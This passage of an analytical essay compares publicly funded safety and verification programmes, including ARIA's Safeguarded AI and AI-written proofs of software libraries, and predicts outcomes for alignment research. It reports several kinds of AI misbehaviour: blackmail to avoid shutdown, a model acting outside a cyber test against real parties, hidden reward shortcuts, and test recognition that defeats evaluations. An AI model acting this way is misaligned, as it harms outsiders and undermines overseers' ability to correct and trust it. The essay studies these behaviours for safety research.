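Much of the original research survived. Mathematicians are still working on a common language for models, specifications and certificates. Ammann compared this goal to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most business databases. She also kept the idea of limiting harm relative to doing nothing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. One of the closed projects, Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", is among the few whose titles concern AI safety as a whole. It may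 have closed simply because it reached its planned end.

### Eight weeks at a time

Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. In *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025), Times Higher Education expected her appointment to raise questions about a shift towards defence research. ARIA said its mission and its reliance on programme directors would stay the same. The turn to cybersecurity began before she took over, so it may not reflect her influence. Gur was still in charge when Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning selection, and in the same November interview Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall and citing HACMS as the precedent.

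Fisher favours this style of management. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she described moving money to teams that succeed and cutting it where the work is failing. She thought a programme fails badly only if nobody learns from it. Her example was a DARPA programme to make synthetic blood. Its manager saw that it would not work, but thought the technology might speed up vaccines and paid a small company called Moderna to try.

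On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million funding call for verified software (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical programs with machine-checked proofs, and to pay a separate "red team" £2–3 million to attack those programs. Expert reviewers comment on the proposals, but the programme director chooses the portfolio and has to justify the choice inside the agency.

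The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week on the results and the next target, which ARIA has to approve. DARPA's phases in HACMS lasted 18 months. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its targets as AI improves, but it gives the red team only one week to test the work of several teams at once, whereas the HACMS testers usually had six weeks for an assessment. The red team can watch the software being built and use AI in its attacks, which may make up for some of the difference.

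One of ARIA's sample targets is the part of a private network, built on the encryption software WireGuard, that decides which devices may connect to which others. As with the stopping car, the proof would need an invariant: only authorised devices can find or reach a given machine. This must stay true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that the encryption is secure and that users are who they claim to be, so an attacker who tricked an employee into approving a device would get in without contradicting the theorem.

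ARIA argued that verified software could give defenders a structural advantage, but it limited this argument to attacks that work purely by sending data to a program. It estimated that these attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Verified code would do little about the rest, which includes phishing and tampering with suppliers.

ARIA also wants the software to be used, so it judges proposals partly on their route to deployment. If a team has made no move to sell or deploy its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may take back the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs in any case, so that outsiders can check them. Fisher had seen HACMS impress its testers and then go years without buyers, and these conditions address that problem much earlier.

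There are no results yet. ARIA had intended to choose the first teams by 31 July and for work to start on 1 September. In November 2026 its *Safeguarded AI* page still said ARIA would name the successful teams "in the coming months". The agency was accepting further proposals and reviewing them every quarter, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the latest cut-off. Work may have begun without an announcement. The programme ends in late 2027, so a team that joins in early 2027 will have time for only about five cycles.

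### 180 million lines of proof

Dalrymple had bet that general-purpose models would learn to write proofs without ARIA's help. Eleven months later there was strong evidence that he was right. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem reported that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

The project started from the existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to open-source programs and looks for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the researchers automatically turned each test into a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes can make the test program crash. Claude then tried to prove each theorem, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected the attempt.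 When a theorem was false, the failed proof could lead to a bug. Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). That is hundreds of times the length of the seL4 kernel's proof, which took experts eleven person-years. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since machine-written proofs need not be concise, and proving that a program never crashes is much easier than proving that a kernel meets its full specification. But even allowing generously for these differences, human labour per proof has fallen enormously. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) said that verification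 had previously taken years of expert effort, which had made it impractical for most projects.

Mistakes by the AI matter little here because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected proofs to suit language models for this reason. But the checker then becomes the target for attack, and ARIA warned that AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaw in the checker. ARIA offered to fund teams to verify the checkers themselves.

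Claude's proofs fall short of showing that the 123 libraries are correct. The theorems concern test programs that run one task at a time on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common in computers and phones than those from Intel or Arm. They cover the compiled instructions, so a faulty compiler could not undermine them, but they don't cover code that the tests never reach. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer, so an image library that returned a blank picture every time would pass.

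In one case the researchers went further and had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format, zlib, follows the published standard. But that standard already existed, and "does not crash" means the same for every program, so neither task required anyone to work out what people wanted from the software.

That work now takes the most effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argued that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but Ammann reached much the same conclusion and made it a research topic. She wants tools that show people the hidden assumptions and odd cases in a specification before they approve it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal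 verification and thinks AI has made it mainstream, but says he still feels little confidence when he hears that a system has been formally verified.

Proofs also cost money to produce. ARIA expects a blue team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Over seven cycles that would be up to £1.4 million, around half of a typical grant. A team of two to four people can now attempt what once took a large group several years, but computing uses up much of the saving in salaries.

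### A manager's freedom, or a retreat from alignment?

Stopping the machine-learning selection looks like good research management. Dalrymple changed his mind before spending the £18 million, and his superiors backed him at once. The NSF could not easily have done this, because it normally lets a grant run to its end even if circumstances have changed. The competing teams lost several months of work, but ARIA had paid them for it.

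The proof-writing results only partly support his decision, because the cancelled team was also supposed to build models of complicated physical systems and train controllers that are easy to verify. Claude's success with compiled code does not show that it can write a trustworthy model of a power grid, for which nobody has the equivalent of the source code. General-purpose models may learn to do this too, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on the scale of the software proofs. A handful of people made the decision in a few conversations, so little would have stopped them if they had been wrong.

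The new programme is also a retreat from the aims of 2024. The gatekeeper was meant to approve a powerful AI's actions before they affected the world, whereas a verified network or login program protects a computer from attackers. Such a program would limit the damage from an AI that tried to break in, but not from one that gave its users harmful advice or made bad decisions with access it legitimately had. As Ammann acknowledges, the new approach still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are, so the programme now relies on other people to solve part of the problem it set out to avoid. Ammann asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

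The change is defensible. Dalrymple's original plan already included defending society against rogue AI, and secure software is a large part of that. ARIA's targets include the systems companies use to run AI models, where a proof could help stop someone stealing a model or tampering with its output. If the political agreement was unattainable, even a perfect gatekeeper for power grids would have made little difference to how companies release their most powerful models.

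ARIA used its freedom well, but it used it to leave the alignment problem largely to others. It also gave up the chance to test the 2024 design in places like the grid and the supply chain, where the objections about modelling the world and writing specifications for it were always going to be hardest to answer. Software is the easiest place to apply the design, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and a crash is easy to define. By Fisher's own standard, ARIA has learned something about the politics of gatekeepers and the pace of AI, but much less about whether a gatekeeper would work.

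## What the cases have in common and what they predict for alignment

The last column of the table shows the number of years from the start of the public research until someone outside the project used a result or wrote it into a standard. For HACMS, the count starts with the programme itself because other governments had paid for the earlier work.

| Case | Who wrote the specification | Who selected the work | What measured success | Who used the result | Years to use |
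|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Cyber-Physical Systems | Each research team | NSF officers, advised by outside experts | Each team's own evaluation | Mostly other researchers | Little routine industrial use after 17 |
| HACMS | The project teams, within DARPA's goal | A DARPA programme manager | Attacks by hired hackers | Defence suppliers, mainly of the seL4 kernel | At most 8 |
| Auto GCAS | Air Force and NASA engineers, with test pilots | The Air Force and its partners | Test recoveries and needless interventions | F-16 squadrons | 30 |
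| ACAS X and DAIDALUS | FAA developers; RTCA's committee with NASA | The FAA and NASA | Simulated risk and alerts; proofs | Standards committees | 8 and 12, to a standard |
| Assured Autonomy and the verification competitions | DARPA and Boeing; anyone who proposed a benchmark | A programme manager; a vote of competing teams | Teams' own measures; points | Verification researchers | No fielded vehicle after 9 |
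| Self-driving cars (PEGASUS) | Carmakers, suppliers and institutes | The partners, with a German ministry as co-funder | Coverage of known scenarios | The drafters of ISO 34502 | About 7, to a standard |
| AI safety grants (NSF and UK) | Each research team | Merit review; AISI's staff and selection board | Safety plans and milestones | Nobody known yet | Too early |
| Safeguarded AI | Project teams, against targets ARIA approves | ARIA's programme director | First a simulated contest, now attacks | Nobody known yet | Too early |

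### How much credit the money deserves

Four of the eight cases produced a standard or a result that was put to use within the period: the kernel, the F-16 monitor, the aviation standards and the German scenario method. This success rate is probably far above the average for public research, because the cases are well-known programmes and projects that end quietly after a few conference papers leave no records to study. GAO's auditors could not establish how 150 completed DARPA programmes had fared, so nobody knows how many failures had the same features as HACMS.

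With only four successes, it is also easy to find a pattern by luck. Suppose half of all programmes have some feature, such as an industrial partner, and it makes no difference to the outcome. The chance that all four successes have it is 1 in 16. Someone who checks ten unrelated features like this has a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that all four share.

Public money mattered most for Auto GCAS, because the Air Force was the customer and no airline or carmaker had a reason to pay for it. It mattered less for neural-network verification, where an Intel grant helped fund Reluplex before DARPA had announced its programme, and least for the following-distance rule that Mobileye developed as a business. HACMS is in between, since DARPA paid for the helicopter but not the original kernel.

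A funder could measure its programme's effect better by tracking the applicants it rejects. AISI shortlisted 101 applications to the Alignment Project and funded 60, so 41 passed a first review but were not funded. Comparing all 41 with the 60 would overstate the programme's effect, because the selection board presumably picked the stronger proposals. Comparing only the applications just above and just below the funding cutoff would be less biased, and choosing among near-ties by lottery would reduce the bias further.

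The cases nevertheless suggest five predictions about publicly funded alignment research. All of them could be wrong, and each has a case that suggests the opposite.

### Results transfer when a buyer or regulator owns a written requirement

Pilots would not leave Auto GCAS switched on until it met their limit on needless interventions. RTCA adopted DAIDALUS for its drone standard when its committee needed a numerical definition of "well clear". HACMS had no such requirement to meet, and eight years after the programme ended, DARPA was still paying the armed services to try the HACMS tools.

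The seL4 kernel goes against the prediction, because no buyer had ordered it and its use spread after its developers gave the code away. A written requirement is also not enough if nobody has to meet it. For example, the FAA approved ACAS X in 2020, but airlines can still fly without it.

In alignment, the developers write most of the requirements themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds the company had changed since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas the FAA could settle a similar disagreement between an avionics manufacturer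 and an outside expert about ACAS X.

By 2030 it should be possible to list the publicly funded alignment methods that at least two competing developers use routinely. The prediction is wrong if methods that some government or large customer had required in writing make up no larger a share of that list than of published methods in general.

### Simple safeguards come before proofs about the untrusted part

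Boeing's engineers confined Linux instead of verifying it, the Air Force built a system to monitor the pilot, and Collins Aerospace built one to monitor a neural network for taxiing aircraft that nobody could verify. AI companies have done something similar. Anthropic's report describes monitoring of the company's internal use, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and classifiers that block actions. The company argues only that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment in the model itself is "very unlikely".

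An accident in 2026 shows why the simple measures come first. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default, a change it could make without first working out why the model had behaved as it did.

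The F-16 could always pull up, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to stop it. Stopping the agent works against an attack on a network but does nothing about bad advice that somebody has already followed. So companies may adopt monitors quickly and still leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries fit this prediction poorly, because they concern the untrusted code itself and became practical as soon as an AI could write them cheaply. The 60 projects in the Alignment Project are a reasonable test if some produce monitors and others produce theorems about training. The prediction fails if developers rely on one of the theorems before they adopt any of the monitors.

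### Benchmarks speed up tools but draw work towards what is scored

Verification tools became much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, and researchers redesigned other networks so that the tools could analyse them. Alignment researchers face an additional problem, because training can teach a model to pass a test without having the property the test is meant to check.

Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 responses that did not take the unethical route. Bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced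 it to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much training text reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, did just as well on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did best in a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on the test-like scenarios had improved test scores without a matching improvement in such audits. A funder who looked only at the original tests would have missed this difference.

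The problem also appeared in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

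*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related accident at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone counting only the shortcuts it mentioned would have reported a large improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

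Working towards a number is sometimes worthwhile. The F-16 engineers spent years fitting their errors into a budget of 1.5 seconds, which made sense because the pilots who would use the system had supplied the figure. A funder could test whether benchmarks are distorting alignment work by paying an independent group to keep a second set of audits secret. If scores rise much faster on the public tests than on the secret ones, the benchmarks are distorting the work, but if both rise together, the worry is exaggerated.

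### Long continuity builds a field more than one large round

NASA's Langley researchers had been publishing proofs for twelve years when DO-365 appeared, and the logic that Platzer developed at AVACS took fourteen years to reach a developer of driving software. DARPA's races are a counter-example to this slow pace, because three races in four years supplied many of the people who started the self-driving industry.

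Project selection is also unreliable enough to make a single large funding round risky. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten alignment and safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers judging each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, the others agreed only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

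The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs. UK AISI had asked a similar question for the Alignment Project, whether people judge AI systems better if they can discuss their preferences first. Discussion alone did not help here, since overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. Agreement reached 68 per cent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. When that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others agreed about four times in five. Reviewers of medical grants have the same trouble when proposals are close.

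Real panels probably do better than this. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal, and proposals from a single AI model may resemble one another more than real applications do. But AISI's staff had only a week to review 800 applications, and some of the roughly 700 they rejected would probably have passed on another reading. A second round would let those applicants try again and let AISI fund people whose first project had gone well.

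Funders can't yet rely on AI to choose between proposals either. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

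The Alignment Project's second round did not open, which accidentally made a test possible. By 2031, someone could count how many of the project's 60 teams still work on alignment and compare the proportion with that of similar teams whose funders renewed their grants. If the proportions are equal, one round was enough to keep teams working on alignment.

### Once proofs are cheap, specifications are the bottleneck

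The geofence fault in HACMS came from a specification. The researchers who had Claude verify software libraries largely avoided such faults by requiring only that test programs never crash.

A language model's closest equivalent to a specification is a document in ordinary English, such as the constitution in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. To produce the training data about advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft answers and then rewrite each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for models trained on the first drafts.

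They had also tried using the scoring model from Anthropic's ordinary training to select good examples. It did worse than a simple filter that only checked whether the response had avoided the bait. They thought this was because the scoring model, like Claude at the time, had not learned well how an AI should behave in such situations. A faster computer or a better theorem prover would not have corrected that.

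Neither the specification nor the proofs caused most of the delay in ACAS X, which suggests that the bottleneck could be elsewhere. The prediction also assumes that important properties can be proved easily, and nobody can do that yet for a network the size of a language model.

ARIA's new software programme can test the prediction, because its teams have to publish their specifications and a red team attacks the results. Whenever an attack succeeds, an outsider could ask whether it exploited a wrong requirement or assumption, or code that nobody had managed to prove. If most successful attacks exploit unproved code, proofs are still the bottleneck.

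### Where the comparison fails

Jeannin and colleagues could examine the entire ACAS X table, and the HACMS hackers had the source code. But a few companies own the most capable AI models, and outsiders see only what those companies allow. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. The three METR researchers thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because of its models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

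Fuller access brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

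One reason to accept such terms, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch failures during training or the company's own use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

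*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions Apollo works under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the arrangement appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A professor with a public grant has no automatic right to even this restricted access.

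The lack of an agreed specification is also a deeper problem for alignment than it was for drones. RTCA's members disagreed about the numbers that should define "well clear", but they all wanted aircraft to stay apart. Anthropic's constitution is one company's view of how an AI should behave. Two developers could each follow their own document perfectly and still release models that respond in opposite ways to a legal but harmful request.

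Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, and running ten times as many will only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The F-16's 1,670 test recoveries had their own biases, but not this one, because an aircraft cannot recognise a test.

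Models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older models partly because they were initially trained before the blackmail test was published, so their initial training data could not have described it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the cyber tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations are that the newer models were trained better and that they recognised they were being tested.

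Finally, alignment research can move faster than a grant cycle. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A three-year grant to reduce one of those failures could be out of date soon after it starts. The pace may not be the same everywhere, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it overall.

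### Can public money still steer the work?

There is a strong argument that public research funding can't do much for alignment. Anthropic and Google ran the training experiments described here on their own models, with more computing power than a university grant could buy. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning project because ordinary commercial models were catching up with what it had planned to fund. Private funders can also move faster, as Resolution's $160 million grant showed. Developers who want a safety method can pay for it and test it within weeks, and a paper from a publicly funded laboratory will not make the others use it. Self-driving cars seem to confirm this, since Waymo built a good injury record without waiting for anyone to prove its cars safe.

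That argument is convincing for research that tries to improve a score companies already track, but weaker for questions nobody has learned to measure. The automated researchers succeeded on failures that people had already described well, and the TASTE results suggest that models are still poor at judging which new questions are worth pursuing. Companies have less reason to pay for slow work with no product in sight, as was the case when Platzer was developing his logic. Much of that work will lead nowhere, as did much of the work on verified autonomy, but the few parts of verified autonomy that succeeded made HACMS and the ACAS X proofs possible.

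Governments can also do things that a grant cannot. AISI tested Mythos 5 and published what happened, and Anthropic then publicly investigated the model's behaviour. The test affected outsiders, which reflects badly on AISI's precautions, but the incident illustrates why a tester should not need the developer's permission to publish. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its outside assessments as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord, so political pressure may have secured outside assessments that research funding had not.

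An alignment funder that only awards grants lacks the FAA's power to refuse approval. Another round of grants on problems the companies are already working on would help such a funder less than a legal right for a few vetted researchers to examine the leading models and related evidence, including what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
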